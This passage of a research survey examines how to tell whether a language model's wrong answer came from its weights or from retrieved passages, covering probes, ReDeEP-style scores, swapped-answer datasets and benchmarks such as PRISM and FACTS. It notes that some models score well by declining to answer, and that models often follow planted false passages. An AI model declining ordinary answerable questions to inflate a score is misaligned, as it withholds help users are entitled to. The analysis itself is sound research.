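where $m$ is the amount of belief. If the classifier without passages puts 0.7 on supported and 0.1 on unsupported, and the one with passages puts 0.1 and 0.8, the conflict is $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.57$.

Of everything these methods produce, the groups come closest to labelling the cause, but the conflict score is harder to interpret. "Supported" covers both groups in which the passages contain the answer, so the classifier without passages must predict from the question alone whether the search succeeded. A high $\kappa$ means that the two classifiers disagree about whether it succeeded, which is different from a conflict between the answer stored in the weights (1986) and the one on the page (1987).

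Shin and colleagues use the scores to train the model, then test how well it chooses between answering and declining. On a combined measure of both, from 0 to 1, their method, ERA, scored 0.545 with Qwen3-8B and 0.604 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.465 and 0.524 for the best earlier method. Removing the classifier that works without the passages made the model noticeably worse at declining, so measuring uncertainty without them helps, even if it doesn't explain individual errors.

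## Reading the source of an answer from the model's internal states

Comparing answers with and without the passages takes at least two runs of the model, and usually many more to rule out chance. A probe may be able to identify the source of an answer from a single run. To copy a name from a passage, a model has to draw on earlier tokens in the prompt, and to recall a name, it has to draw on its weights. If the two processes leave different traces in the hidden states, a probe can learn to tell them apart. (The probes that Zhou and colleagues trained predict whether an answer is right, not where it came from.)

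Knowing the source of a wrong answer isn't enough to identify its cause. If a model copies the wrong year, 1987, from a page about Bob Marley's museum, the page is the source, but the model might have given a different wrong year without it.

### Training examples with only one source

To train such a probe, Brink and colleagues built AttriWiki, a dataset in which each prompt gives the model only one possible source for the answer. They took 20,000 Wikipedia pages and used GPT-4o mini to select up to three names from each passage.

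The team then tested whether the target model could produce each name without reading it. For King Henry III, they asked the model in one test who was king of England during the Battle of Evesham. Another test used a dialogue in which one speaker has forgotten the name and the other supplies it. In the third, they gave the model the passage up to where the name first appears. The model counted as knowing the name if it succeeded in any of the tests.

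If tests showed that the model could recall the name, GPT-4o mini removed every mention of it from the passage, so the model had to answer from memory. If they didn't, the name stayed in the passage, and GPT-4o mini removed a different name so that both kinds of passage contained similar edits. Each prompt ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named". This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B). Three failed tests don't prove that a model can't recall a name, so each model could probably have recalled some of the names it was supposed to read from the passage.

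Brink and colleagues recorded the hidden states at the first token of the model's completion and at the last token of the name. Their simplest probe uses only the final layer. A better one blends the hidden states $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ of all the layers:

$$\bar{\mathbf{h}} = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell \mathbf{h}_\ell \qquad p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \bar{\mathbf{h}} + b)$$

The probe learns the layer weights $\alpha_\ell$, which are positive and add up to 1, together with $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$. Its output $p$ is the probability that the answer came from the model's weights. A third version replaces the linear formula for $p$ with a small neural network.

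The team graded the probes by macro-F1. For each class (weights or context), precision $P$ is the share of the probe's labels for that class that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the class's examples that it finds. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, and macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores. The table gives the range across the three models:

| Probe | First token of the completion | Last token of the name |
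|---|---|---|
| **Linear, final layer only** | 0.835–0.844 | 0.854–0.904 |
| **Linear, all layers** | 0.912–0.922 | 0.935–0.958 |
| **Small neural network, all layers** | 0.922–0.933 | 0.949–0.961 |

Some of this success may come from the subject matter. Classifiers given only the text of the passages reached 0.65 to 0.68. Passages with well-known names used broader vocabulary, such as "countries" and "nationalities", while the others more often had phrases like "born in".

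### What the probe might be detecting instead

In AttriWiki, the name is in the prompt whenever the context is the source, and the model has learned the name whenever the weights are the source. A probe could therefore score well by detecting a repeated name or a familiar one.

Brink and colleagues first tried the linear probe on two other datasets. It was right 92–99.6% of the time on SQuAD questions that the models could answer only with the passage, and 96–99.6% of the time on WebQuestions, which has no passages. But a probe that simply detected the presence of a passage would have done just as well, so the team made three harder tests from SQuAD:

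| Passage in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| **A random paragraph, for a question the model can answer alone** | 92% of answers attributed to the weights |
| **The original passage, for a question the model can answer alone** | 87.1% attributed to the context |
| **An unrelated paragraph that happens to contain the right answer** | 72.4% correct with the linear probe, 54.1% with the neural network |

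The 92% shows that the probe detects more than the presence of a passage, and the 87.1% shows that it detects more than whether the model knows the fact. But a probe that only checks whether the answer's words occur in the prompt could also produce both results. The last test examines this possibility. The neural network did little better than guessing, so it seems to have learned mostly to spot repetition. The linear probe did better, but its performance also clearly dropped.

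The labels in that last test are also less certain than the others. The team didn't verify that the paragraphs were unrelated, and a model may copy a name even from an unrelated text. Even so, chance matches are a practical problem, because if a model recalls 1987 from its weights and the page mentions 1987 for some other reason, the probe may wrongly identify the page as the source.

### Wrong sources and wrong answers

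The team also tested whether models make more errors when they use the wrong source. When a model could answer a question alone, the team added a random passage, so the weights were the right source. When it could not, the team gave it the original passage, so the context was the right source. The probe then determined which source the model had used.

Error rates were higher when the model used the wrong source. The rate was up to about 70% higher when the model followed a misleading passage than when it relied on its own knowledge, but only about 30% higher when it relied on its own knowledge and needed the passage. These increases are relative, so a 70% rise would take an error rate from 20% to 34%.

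The misleading passages were random paragraphs, not false ones, so the 70% measures distraction. The comparison also shows only a correlation, because nobody forced the model to switch sources. A hard question might cause the model both to use the wrong source and to answer wrongly. Many errors remained when the model used the right source. A model can misread the right passage, for instance, so a source label doesn't show whether an answer is correct.

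### Probes trained on contradictions

In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) trained an earlier probe on prompts in which the context contradicts the model's own answer. They first recorded the model's answer to a simple factual prompt, whether or not it was true. They then put a contradictory statement in front of the prompt, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", choosing a replacement answer to which the model assigned a very low probability. They labelled the source as the context if the model completed the prompt with the replacement, and as the model's weights if it gave its original answer. They discarded all other answers.

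The models usually followed the planted statement. Llama 3 8B, for example, placed the headquarters of the US Centers for Disease Control in Lyon. Pythia-1.4B did not follow the statement that Harare is the capital of Florida and answered "Zimbabwe". Such exceptions were rare, so the team had only about 2,000 of some 10,000 prompts left after balancing the two classes.

A linear probe on Pythia-1.4B predicted the source of an answer with up to 87% accuracy when tested on kinds of facts that were absent from the probe's training data. As a control, the team trained a probe on the first token of the prompt, which comes before the contradiction, and its accuracy was about 50%, as expected. However, the results depended heavily on the choice of examples for the balanced set, with a standard deviation of up to 11 percentage points between random selections.

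Brink and colleagues object that such a probe may learn how a model resolves contradictions, which is different from learning where an answer came from. They compared the two kinds of probe on contradictory prompts like those of Tighidet and colleagues:

| Macro-F1 | Trained on contradictions | Trained on AttriWiki |
|---|---|---|
| **Mistral 7B** | 0.745 | 0.806 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 0.640 | 0.771 |
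| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 0.757 | 0.793 |

The AttriWiki probe did better than the other probe on all three models, although its training data contained no planted contradictions. Part of its advantage may come from using the hidden state at the first token of the answer, while the other probe uses the last token before the answer. But it did worse on some subjects. For facts about companies and products, it scored 0.633 on Qwen, against 0.762 for the other probe, because AttriWiki contains almost no such facts.

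When a false passage overrides something the model knows, the prompt contains this kind of contradiction. The scores of 0.77 to 0.81 are therefore a better guide than the 0.96 on AttriWiki to how well the AttriWiki probe would explain these errors.

### ReDeEP's two scores

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) separately measures how much a model uses each source. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes the result using its own weights. Earlier research suggests that feed-forward layers store much of a model's factual knowledge. Attention heads and feed-forward layers both add their output to the hidden state.

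The *external context score* estimates how closely a new token reflects the passages. For each attention head $h$ in layer $l$, the method finds the 10% of passage tokens that receive the most attention and averages their final hidden states into one vector, $\mathbf{e}$. It then compares $\mathbf{e}$ with the final hidden state $\mathbf{x}_n$ of the new token $n$:

$$E_n^{l,h} = \frac{\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{x}_n}{\lVert \mathbf{e} \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{x}_n \rVert}$$

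This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

The *parametric knowledge score* estimates how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. The method takes the hidden state just before and just after the layer and converts each into probabilities for the next token, as if the model stopped there. This conversion is known as the logit lens. If the two sets of probabilities are $q_{\text{before}}$ and $q_{\text{after}}$, the score is

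$$P_n^l = \mathrm{JSD}(q_{\text{before}} \,\|\, q_{\text{after}})$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two are identical and grows as they move apart.

ReDeEP combines the scores by regression:

$$H_n = \alpha \sum_{l \in \mathcal{F}} P_n^l - \beta \sum_{(l,h) \in \mathcal{A}} E_n^{l,h}$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is a set of attention heads that tend to copy text, $\mathcal{F}$ is a set of late feed-forward layers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive. An answer's score is the average over its tokens. A high score means the model drew little on the passages while the feed-forward layers changed the predictions a lot. A second version scores larger chunks of text instead of single tokens.

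Sun and colleagues define a hallucination as a statement that contradicts accurate and relevant passages or has no support in them, which makes it a faithfulness error. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores for faithful answers than for hallucinated ones. Disturbing the selected heads and layers affected the probability of faithful answers more than disturbing other heads and layers did, so their link to faithfulness is more than a correlation.

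The team tested the method on RAGTruth, which includes summaries and descriptions of data as well as answers to questions, and on Dolly, another set with accurate passages. The AUROCs were:

| | ReDeEP, by token | ReDeEP, by chunk | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 7B, RAGTruth** | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.729 |
| **Llama 2 7B, Dolly** | 0.688 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| **Llama 2 13B, RAGTruth** | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.809 |
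| **Llama 2 13B, Dolly** | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.721 |
| **Llama 3 8B, RAGTruth** | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.709 |
| **Llama 3 8B, Dolly** | 0.670 | 0.735 | 0.704 |

The chunk version beat the best rival in all six cases, by about 0.02 on RAGTruth and 0.03 to 0.12 on Dolly. The published table may contain a copying mistake, since four rival methods have identical scores for Llama 2 7B and 13B to four decimal places. None of the four was the best rival, so the margins would not change.

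### When the passage is wrong

Because ReDeEP assumes that the passages are accurate, it detects overuse of the model's own knowledge and not misleading text. If it works as intended, it should respond to the museum question like this:

| Page gives | Model answers | Likely source | ReDeEP score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1986 (true)** | 1986 | Page | Low | Right answer accepted |
| **1986 (true)** | 1987 | Weights | High | Error caught |
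| **1987 (false)** | 1987 | Page | Low | Error missed |
| **1987 (false)** | 1986 | Weights | High | False alarm |

Sun and colleagues also use the scores to correct answers. When the score is high, their method strengthens the copying heads and weakens the feed-forward layers. This should help when the page is accurate, but a false page would push the model's answer from 1986 towards 1987.

The parametric knowledge score is also easy to misread because it measures how much a layer changes the prediction, not whether the layer supplied a fact. Sun and colleagues found lower scores when the model knew the right answer than when it hallucinated, so a high score may indicate missing knowledge. *FACTUM* (2026), which describes a false-citation detector, also criticises the logit lens as an unreliable guide to what a hidden state contains.

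### Successors to ReDeEP

In *SEReDeEP*, Wang (2025) keeps the regression but replaces both scores with ones based on semantic entropy. Computing semantic entropy normally requires sampling several answers, so Wang uses probes that estimate it from a single hidden state. The new parametric score is the change in estimated entropy across a feed-forward layer.

The paper reports accuracy improvements of 3–10% over ReDeEP, but its results table shows smaller gains. Accuracy rose by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points in five of the six comparisons and fell by 1.2 points in the sixth. AUROC rose by 0.012 on average.

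In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied ReDeEP's scores to answers from GPT-4.1 mini, a model whose weights are not public. They gave its answers about company financial reports, together with the source documents, to the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B and computed the scores from that model's internal states. A classifier trained on Qwen3-0.6B's own answers detected unsupported answers from GPT-4.1 mini with an F1 of 75.4%, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5 when prompted to judge the same answers. The classifier found 94% of the unsupported answers, but 37% of the answers it flagged were supported.

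This avoids needing GPT-4.1 mini's weights, but it can't identify the source of an answer, because the scores describe how Qwen processes the text, not how GPT-4.1 mini produced it. If GPT-4.1 mini recalled a figure that also appears in the report, Qwen's hidden states could not reveal that the figure was recalled. Tan and colleagues also found that ReDeEP's link between copying heads and hallucinations did not hold in Qwen, so they used the scores from all the heads.

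Other detectors measure the use of context differently. *INTRYGUE* (2026) describes two of them. Lookback Lens compares a model's attention to the context with its attention to the answer it has generated so far. LUMINA runs a with-and-without test, comparing the model's predictions given the real passages with those given random ones, and combines this with a measure of internal knowledge. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) breaks the hidden states into thousands of simpler features and trains a classifier on them. The classifier beat ReDeEP on both RAGTruth and Dolly, with AUROCs above 0.8.

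### Context reliance in the "dark space"

Storing attention scores for long prompts takes a lot of memory, so in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign of context use in the hidden state alone. A model multiplies its last hidden state by a large table of numbers, the *unembedding matrix*, to get a score for every token. Some directions in the hidden state have almost no effect on these scores. The team calls the 5% of directions with the least effect the *dark space*.

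They tested what this space does by shuffling the dark parts of the hidden states between tokens in four layers. As a control, they shuffled other directions just enough to do the same general damage to the model's predictions. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B gave the target answer a higher probability than an alternative. The target was the passage's false answer for the two sets with passages, and the true answer for the others.

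| | No change | Dark space shuffled | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NQ-Swap (false passage)** | 88% | 22% | 81% |
| **ConflictQA (false passage)** | 98% | 54% | 99% |
| **Cities (no passage)** | 100% | 99% | 83% |
| **Sports (no passage)** | 95% | 93% | 81% |
| **Celebrities (no passage)** | 96% | 95% | 80% |

Shuffling the dark space stopped Qwen from following false passages but hardly affected its recall. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, which followed false passages 65% of the time instead of 83% on NQ-Swap, and 92% instead of 96% on ConflictQA. Shuffling also didn't specifically restore the true answer, because the probability of a plausible answer found in neither source rose by almost the same amount.

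The team's measure of context reliance is the dark share of the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$:

$$\mathrm{DMR} = \frac{\lVert P_{\text{dark}}\, \mathbf{h} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert}$$

where $P_{\text{dark}}$ keeps only the dark directions. Their detector, DarkLens, replaces ReDeEP's context score with this ratio and keeps the parametric knowledge score. On questions from MS MARCO, the AUROCs for detecting unfaithful answers were:

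| | DarkLens | ReDeEP | LUMINA | Answer probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral 7B** | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| **Llama 2 7B** | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| **Llama 2 13B** | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

DarkLens did better than ReDeEP on all three models, but it beat the plain probability of the answer by only 0.02 to 0.05, about as much as the scores varied between test runs.

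Kuleshova and colleagues point out that DarkLens will not flag an answer that faithfully repeats a false passage. But an investigator who already knows that the answer is wrong could use the ratio to look for the source of the error. High context reliance would suggest that the error came from the passages, and low reliance that it came from the model's weights. The experiments with false passages make this use plausible, at least for Qwen, but Kuleshova and colleagues test the ratio only as a detector of unfaithful text.

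### Does the model recognise the subject?

Other internal signals are directly related to missing knowledge. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features in Gemma 2 models that indicate whether the model recognises a person, film, song or city.

They used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ as a much longer list of features $\mathbf{a}$, most of them zero:

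$$\mathbf{a} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(\mathbf{x} W_{\text{enc}} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{a} W_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Each feature corresponds to one direction in the hidden state, given by a row of $W_{\text{dec}}$.

The team asked the models about attributes of basketball players, films, songs and cities. A name counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They scored each feature by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. The features that best separated known from unknown names did so for all four kinds of name and were in the middle layers. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

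These features also affect what the model does. When the team strengthened the "unknown" feature, Gemma 2 2B declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a fictional player it had previously declined to discuss. The "unknown" feature reduced later heads' attention to the name, which would make it harder for the model to retrieve facts linked to that name.

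A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact a question asks for, so recognition is weaker evidence about the cause of an error than knowledge of the fact itself. For example, a model surely recognises Bob Marley but may never have learned when the museum opened. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that their "unknown" names may include some whose attributes the model knew but failed to recall. In a 2-billion-parameter chat model, they also found a separate feature that responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain information. It predicted wrong answers before the model began to write, with an AUROC of 0.732. None of these experiments included passages, so they don't show whether the features still work when a passage supplies facts about an unfamiliar name.

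### Conflict probes and hallucination probes

A knowledge conflict can lead to a wrong answer, so a probe that detects conflicts might also detect hallucinations. Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2025), in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tested this in both directions:

| Probe | Model | On its own task | On the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
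| **Trained to detect conflicts** | Llama 3 8B | About 80% accuracy | AUROC close to 0.5 |
| **Trained to detect hallucinations** | Falcon-7B | Up to 68% accuracy | AUROC close to 0.5 |

Neither probe worked on the other's task. This fits the view that following a false passage and hallucinating are different problems, since a model may resist a false passage and may also hallucinate with no passage at all. But the test can't show that they have separate mechanisms. The conflict probe was trained on prompts with passages, while in the hallucination test Llama read questions paired with answers from other models. Llama had not made those errors itself, and the change of format alone could have made the probe fail. Each direction of the test also used only one model.

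The performance of a general hallucination detector can depend heavily on the source of the answer. *RAGognizer* (2026), which adds a detector to a model during training, had an AUROC of 0.938 when the passages contradicted the model's knowledge but only 0.693 when there were no passages. The best competing detector in the test without passages was a probe trained on errors of parametric knowledge, with an AUROC of 0.723.

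### Access, cost and model size

All these methods need access to a model's hidden states, and some also need its attention scores. Developers have this access to their own models, but outsiders have it only for models with public weights. For example, someone investigating Google's AI Overviews from outside could not use these methods on the model that wrote the answer.

Storing the attention scores can also be impractical, because their number grows with the square of the prompt's length. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), a benchmark with long contexts, ReDeEP could not process some of the answers, so those answers received a neutral score of 0.5.

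Each model also needs its own probe, and a new version of the model may need another. This is inexpensive at the size Brink and colleagues tested. Adding Qwen to AttriWiki cost $2.33 in GPT-4o mini fees, and preparing the data for one model takes up to ten hours on a single graphics processor. The linear probe trains in under a minute and adds almost no computation to each answer.

These researchers mostly examined the hidden states of small models, with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. Calderon and colleagues found that larger models more often fail to recall a fact than lack it, so larger models may give different results. A probe that attributes an answer to the weights doesn't distinguish between these two failures.

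## Datasets with labels for the cause of an error

Most question-answering datasets pair each question with a correct answer, which is enough to identify an error but not its cause. Labeling the cause requires a further control or test, such as planting a false answer in the passage or first checking whether a particular model knows the true one. Some datasets rely on weaker evidence, such as an annotator's opinion about what caused the error.

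### Swapping the answer in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced *entity substitution*, which turns an ordinary reading test into a knowledge conflict. Their software finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or place, and replaces every mention of that answer in the passage. One item from Natural Questions looks like this:

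| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Who did US fight in world war 1? | The same |
| **Passage** | The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917 | The United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917 |
| **Answer that counts as right** | Germany | Taiwan |
| **Model's answer** | Germany | Germany |

The replacement usually comes from another question in the same dataset and has the same type, such as a place for a place. Other versions control how famous the replacement is, or choose a nonsensical one, such as the United Nations instead of Saint Peter guarding the gates of heaven. Another version only swaps in an alias, such as "Simon Peter" for Saint Peter, which creates no conflict and shows how much a harmless edit changes the answers.

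An answer that stays "Germany" after the swap probably came from the weights, and Longpre and colleagues measure how common this is with the *memorization ratio*:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

$p_o$ is the share of swapped items on which the model gives the original answer, and $p_s$ is the share on which it gives the substitute. Both shares cover only questions that the model answered correctly with the unaltered passage. If a model gives the original answer to 20 of 100 such questions, the substitute to 50 and something else to 30, the ratio is $20/70 \approx 0.29$. The ratio excludes the 30 other answers.

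Those other answers were common. A model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute much more than half the time, and it returned to the original answer in up to 20% of cases. For a model trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, that figure reached 75%. Larger models relied on memory more. (The newer models that Abbas and colleagues tested mostly followed the altered passage.)

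Automatic swaps also spoil some passages. Annotators who read 80 to 100 items of each kind picked the intended answer in 82% of the items with a same-type swap and 91% of the unaltered items. Some "other" answers may therefore come from passages that no longer make sense.

The swaps did not reliably make models less confident. On questions whose answers were not in the training set, a model that adopted the planted answer was less confident than before the swap only 52% of the time, which is about chance.

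### Whether following the passage is an error

Longpre and colleagues count "Taiwan" as the right answer because they worry about models with outdated knowledge. They want a model to trust a new passage over its memory when facts change, and the swap simulates such a change. Researchers who study misinformation count trusting the passage as an error, as Zhou and colleagues did with their falsified passages. Readers therefore can't interpret an error rate from one of these datasets without knowing which rule it uses.

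The "Taiwan" answers are the relevant ones for studying context-induced errors. But Longpre and colleagues selected questions by the model's answers with the original passage, not by its closed-book answers, so a model that answers "Taiwan" may never have been able to answer "Germany" without a passage.

Later researchers, including Kuleshova and colleagues, usually call the swapped version of Natural Questions NQ-Swap. DisentQA, a related dataset, stores two answers with each item. The "parametric" answer is true, and the "contextual" answer matches the altered passage, so a researcher can apply either rule.

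Even when a dataset records both the true answer and the altered passage's answer, the source of a model's reply can be uncertain. One DisentQA item asks how many chromosomes a human diploid cell has. The true answer is 46. The altered passage gives the total as 2 but still states that a person gets 23 chromosomes from each parent. A model that answers 46 may have recalled the number or added 23 and 23.

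### Adding a test of what the model knows

The first version of the WACK method used passages. In *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked each model every DisentQA question five times without the passage, and kept the question only if at least four answers were right. They built separate datasets for Llama-2-7B and the fine-tuned model Goat-7B.

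They then added the altered passage and compared how highly the model ranked the two stored answers among all possible next tokens:

$$s = \mathrm{Rank}(a_p \mid q, c) - \mathrm{Rank}(a_c \mid q, c)$$

Here $a_p$ is the parametric answer, $a_c$ the contextual answer, $q$ the question and $c$ the passage. A lower rank number means a more probable token. If "2" ranks first and "46" ranks eighth, then $s = 8 - 1 = 7$. Items that score at least a chosen threshold $T$ are labeled "grounded", and those that score $-T$ or less are labeled "hallucination". Favoring "46", the true number of chromosomes, counts as hallucination under this definition because it departs from the passage.

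The "grounded" items are the useful ones for studying misleading context. The model could answer 46 without the passage, but it preferred 2 with the false passage. If a researcher reverses the labels, these items become good candidates for context-induced errors, since the dataset already includes the closed-book half of the test that compares answers with and without the passage.

The labels depend on ranks, but Simhi and colleagues found that a model's preference between two answers poorly predicts which one it will write. A researcher should therefore let the model answer each item in full before calling it an error. The filter removes every question the model can't answer without a passage, so the dataset has no cases in which the model both lacks the knowledge and is given a false passage.

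### PRISM's four classes

PRISM, which Wu and colleagues presented at the computational-linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, is the most ambitious attempt to sort errors by cause. It has 9,448 items in 65 sub-tasks, divided into four classes:

| Class | Definition | Items |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge error** | The weights hold incorrect or outdated information | 1,933 |
| **Knowledge missing** | The weights lack the information | 2,078 |
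| **Reasoning error** | The model has the facts but combines them wrongly | 2,995 |
| **Instruction-following error** | The model knows and reasons correctly but breaks a rule in the prompt, such as a word limit | 2,442 |

None of the four classes is reserved for errors that a misleading passage causes.

The team started with 33,334 candidate items from existing benchmarks, encyclopedias, exams, news reports and synthetic text. After cleaning the items, they used four language-model agents to process each one. The first put it into a standard format, the second looked for evidence that supported the answer, the third assigned the class, and the fourth scored the item's quality. These steps left 14,582 items. Eighty human experts then removed about a third of them, with one panel reviewing the knowledge classes and another reviewing the other two classes.

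Wu and colleagues tested 24 models. Their "hallucination rate" is 100 minus the model's score, which is its accuracy on closed questions and a grade from another model on open ones. These are the rates for seven of the models, in percent:

| | Knowledge error | Knowledge missing | Reasoning error | Instruction-following error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 13.8 | 6.4 | 19.7 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
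| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 16.3 | 12.8 | 17.2 | 10.9 | 14.3 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 16.5 | 8.1 | 21.6 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 17.8 | 5.6 | 24.7 | 15.4 | 15.9 |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 17.4 | 7.0 | 25.9 | 17.9 | 17.0 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 19.8 | 6.2 | 29.5 | 13.1 | 17.2 |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 23.2 | 18.4 | 54.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average, and Qwen3 235B had the lowest among open models. The models differ most on reasoning. The knowledge-missing column is harder to interpret because Llama 3.3 70B did twice as well there as Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model overall.

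### Is the knowledge really missing?

Wu and colleagues do not check whether each model lacks the knowledge. The agent that assigns the class is instructed to pick the mistake a model would be likely to make, based only on the question. It does this before any of the 24 models has answered, so every model gets the same label. The human experts then judge whether the item depends on stored knowledge, but not whether a given model has it.

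How safe the assumption is depends on the kind of item:

| Kind of item | Number | Why a model should lack the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Domain-specific** | 857 | It is specialized or new |
| **Non-public** | 536 | It concerns private thoughts or confidential information |
| **Fictional** | 410 | The experimenters invented it |
| **Timely** | 275 | It is recent or keeps changing |

The assumption that models lack the relevant knowledge is safest for the fictional items, because it stops holding for the timely ones once newer models are trained on text about those events. One example asks about Netflix's $82.7 billion acquisition of Warner Bros., and the expected answer is "No_Info". A newer model trained on text about the deal would be counted as wrong for discussing it.

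The domain-specific items, 41% of the class, are the most doubtful. They include questions from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 71% on these and Gemini 3 Pro scored 26%, but Gemini is unlikely to know that much less science. Excessive caution may explain part of the gap, because the published prompt for one group of domain-specific questions instructs the model to reply that it has no information if it can't verify a claim.

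Since "No_Info" is also the expected answer in the published non-public example, a model can do well by declining. A low rate in this class may therefore show that the model declines when it lacks the knowledge to answer, not that it has few gaps in its knowledge. Averaging adds to this effect because all 22 sub-tasks count equally and 12 are fictional. GPT-5.2 scored close to 100% on the fictional, timely and non-public items, and 93% of the points it lost were on the domain-specific ones.

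An experiment with Llama 3.1 8B shows how this complicates a diagnosis. Wu and colleagues trained the model on mathematical reasoning, which reduced its rate on mathematics problems from 95.0% to 89.1% but raised its knowledge-missing rate from 12.0% to 29.6%. The class label can't show whether the model lost some facts or only became less likely to decline to answer.

The paper's discussion of the knowledge-missing class includes misleading passages, although the method for constructing that class does not use them. In one case study, Qwen3-4B is given a text that says Albert Einstein was born in Paris. Its reasoning includes the correct birthplace, Ulm in Germany, but the model follows the text and answers Paris. Wu and colleagues classify this as "knowledge missing", but it is better described as a context-induced error because the model had already produced the right answer in its reasoning.

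The knowledge-error class has a similar problem. It includes 196 items that ask whether a word, such as "afforest", has the same sense in two sentences. A model can get these wrong without having a false fact stored in its weights.

### HART's labels for parts of an answer

*HART* (Liang, 2026) labels false statements in long answers that Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral Small 24B had already written, whereas PRISM labels questions before any model answers them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with web search, marked the false passages. Each passage has one label for its type (such as a wrong entity or an invented claim) and another for the "error mechanism" behind it. ChatGPT 5.1 then selected evidence from Wikipedia and official websites against each false statement. People corrected the machine labels in batches, and too many disagreements in a batch triggered relabelling.

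The mechanism labels are very uneven:

| Error mechanism | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| **Fabrication heuristic** | 84.3% | 84.4% |
| **Entity mismatch** | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| **Overgeneralization** | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| **Reasoning failure** | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| **Context leakage** | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Liang trained a classifier to predict the mechanism and reports 83.3% accuracy on validation data. If those data have the same mix of labels, always answering "fabrication heuristic" would be correct about 84% of the time, so the classifier may have learned nothing useful about mechanisms.

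The bigger difficulty is that annotators cannot tell from the text alone what caused an error. Claude could check whether a statement was false, but the labelling did not test whether Qwen or Mistral could have answered correctly given another prompt. The label "fabrication heuristic" fits equally well whether the model never stored a fact or stored it and failed to recall it. The human corrections don't solve this, because the people making them had no test of the model's knowledge either. The rarity of "context leakage" is also weak evidence about misleading passages, since the prompts seem to have asked for long answers without supplying retrieved text.

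The evidence labels are more useful. HART's search method ranked suitable evidence first for 80% of Qwen's false statements, compared with 11% for BM25, a standard keyword search. That evidence helps an operator correct the statement, whatever caused the error.

### Separate scores for memory and passages

Some benchmarks don't label individual errors but score a model's memory and its use of outside text separately. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested 15 models on 2,104 closed-book questions, 1,884 questions that they could research with a search tool, and a set of tasks that they had to answer only from a supplied document. (A fourth test uses images.) The results below, in percent, date from December 2025, so they don't cover the newest models:

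| | Right from memory | Declined to answer from memory | Right with search | Accurate to the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 76.4 | 1.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 63.2 | 1.9 | 63.9 | 74.2 |
| **o3** | 57.1 | 1.9 | 74.8 | 36.2 |
| **GPT-5** | 55.8 | 13.3 | 77.7 | 69.6 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 30.6 | 14.0 | 73.2 | 62.1 |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 16.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 | 58.3 |

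The scores measure different abilities. OpenAI's o3 scored much higher than Claude Opus 4.5 when answering from memory but much lower when given a document. A model that remembers more doesn't necessarily make fewer false statements. GPT-5 mini answered about 16% of the memory questions wrongly, compared with about 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, because GPT-5 mini declined to answer so often.

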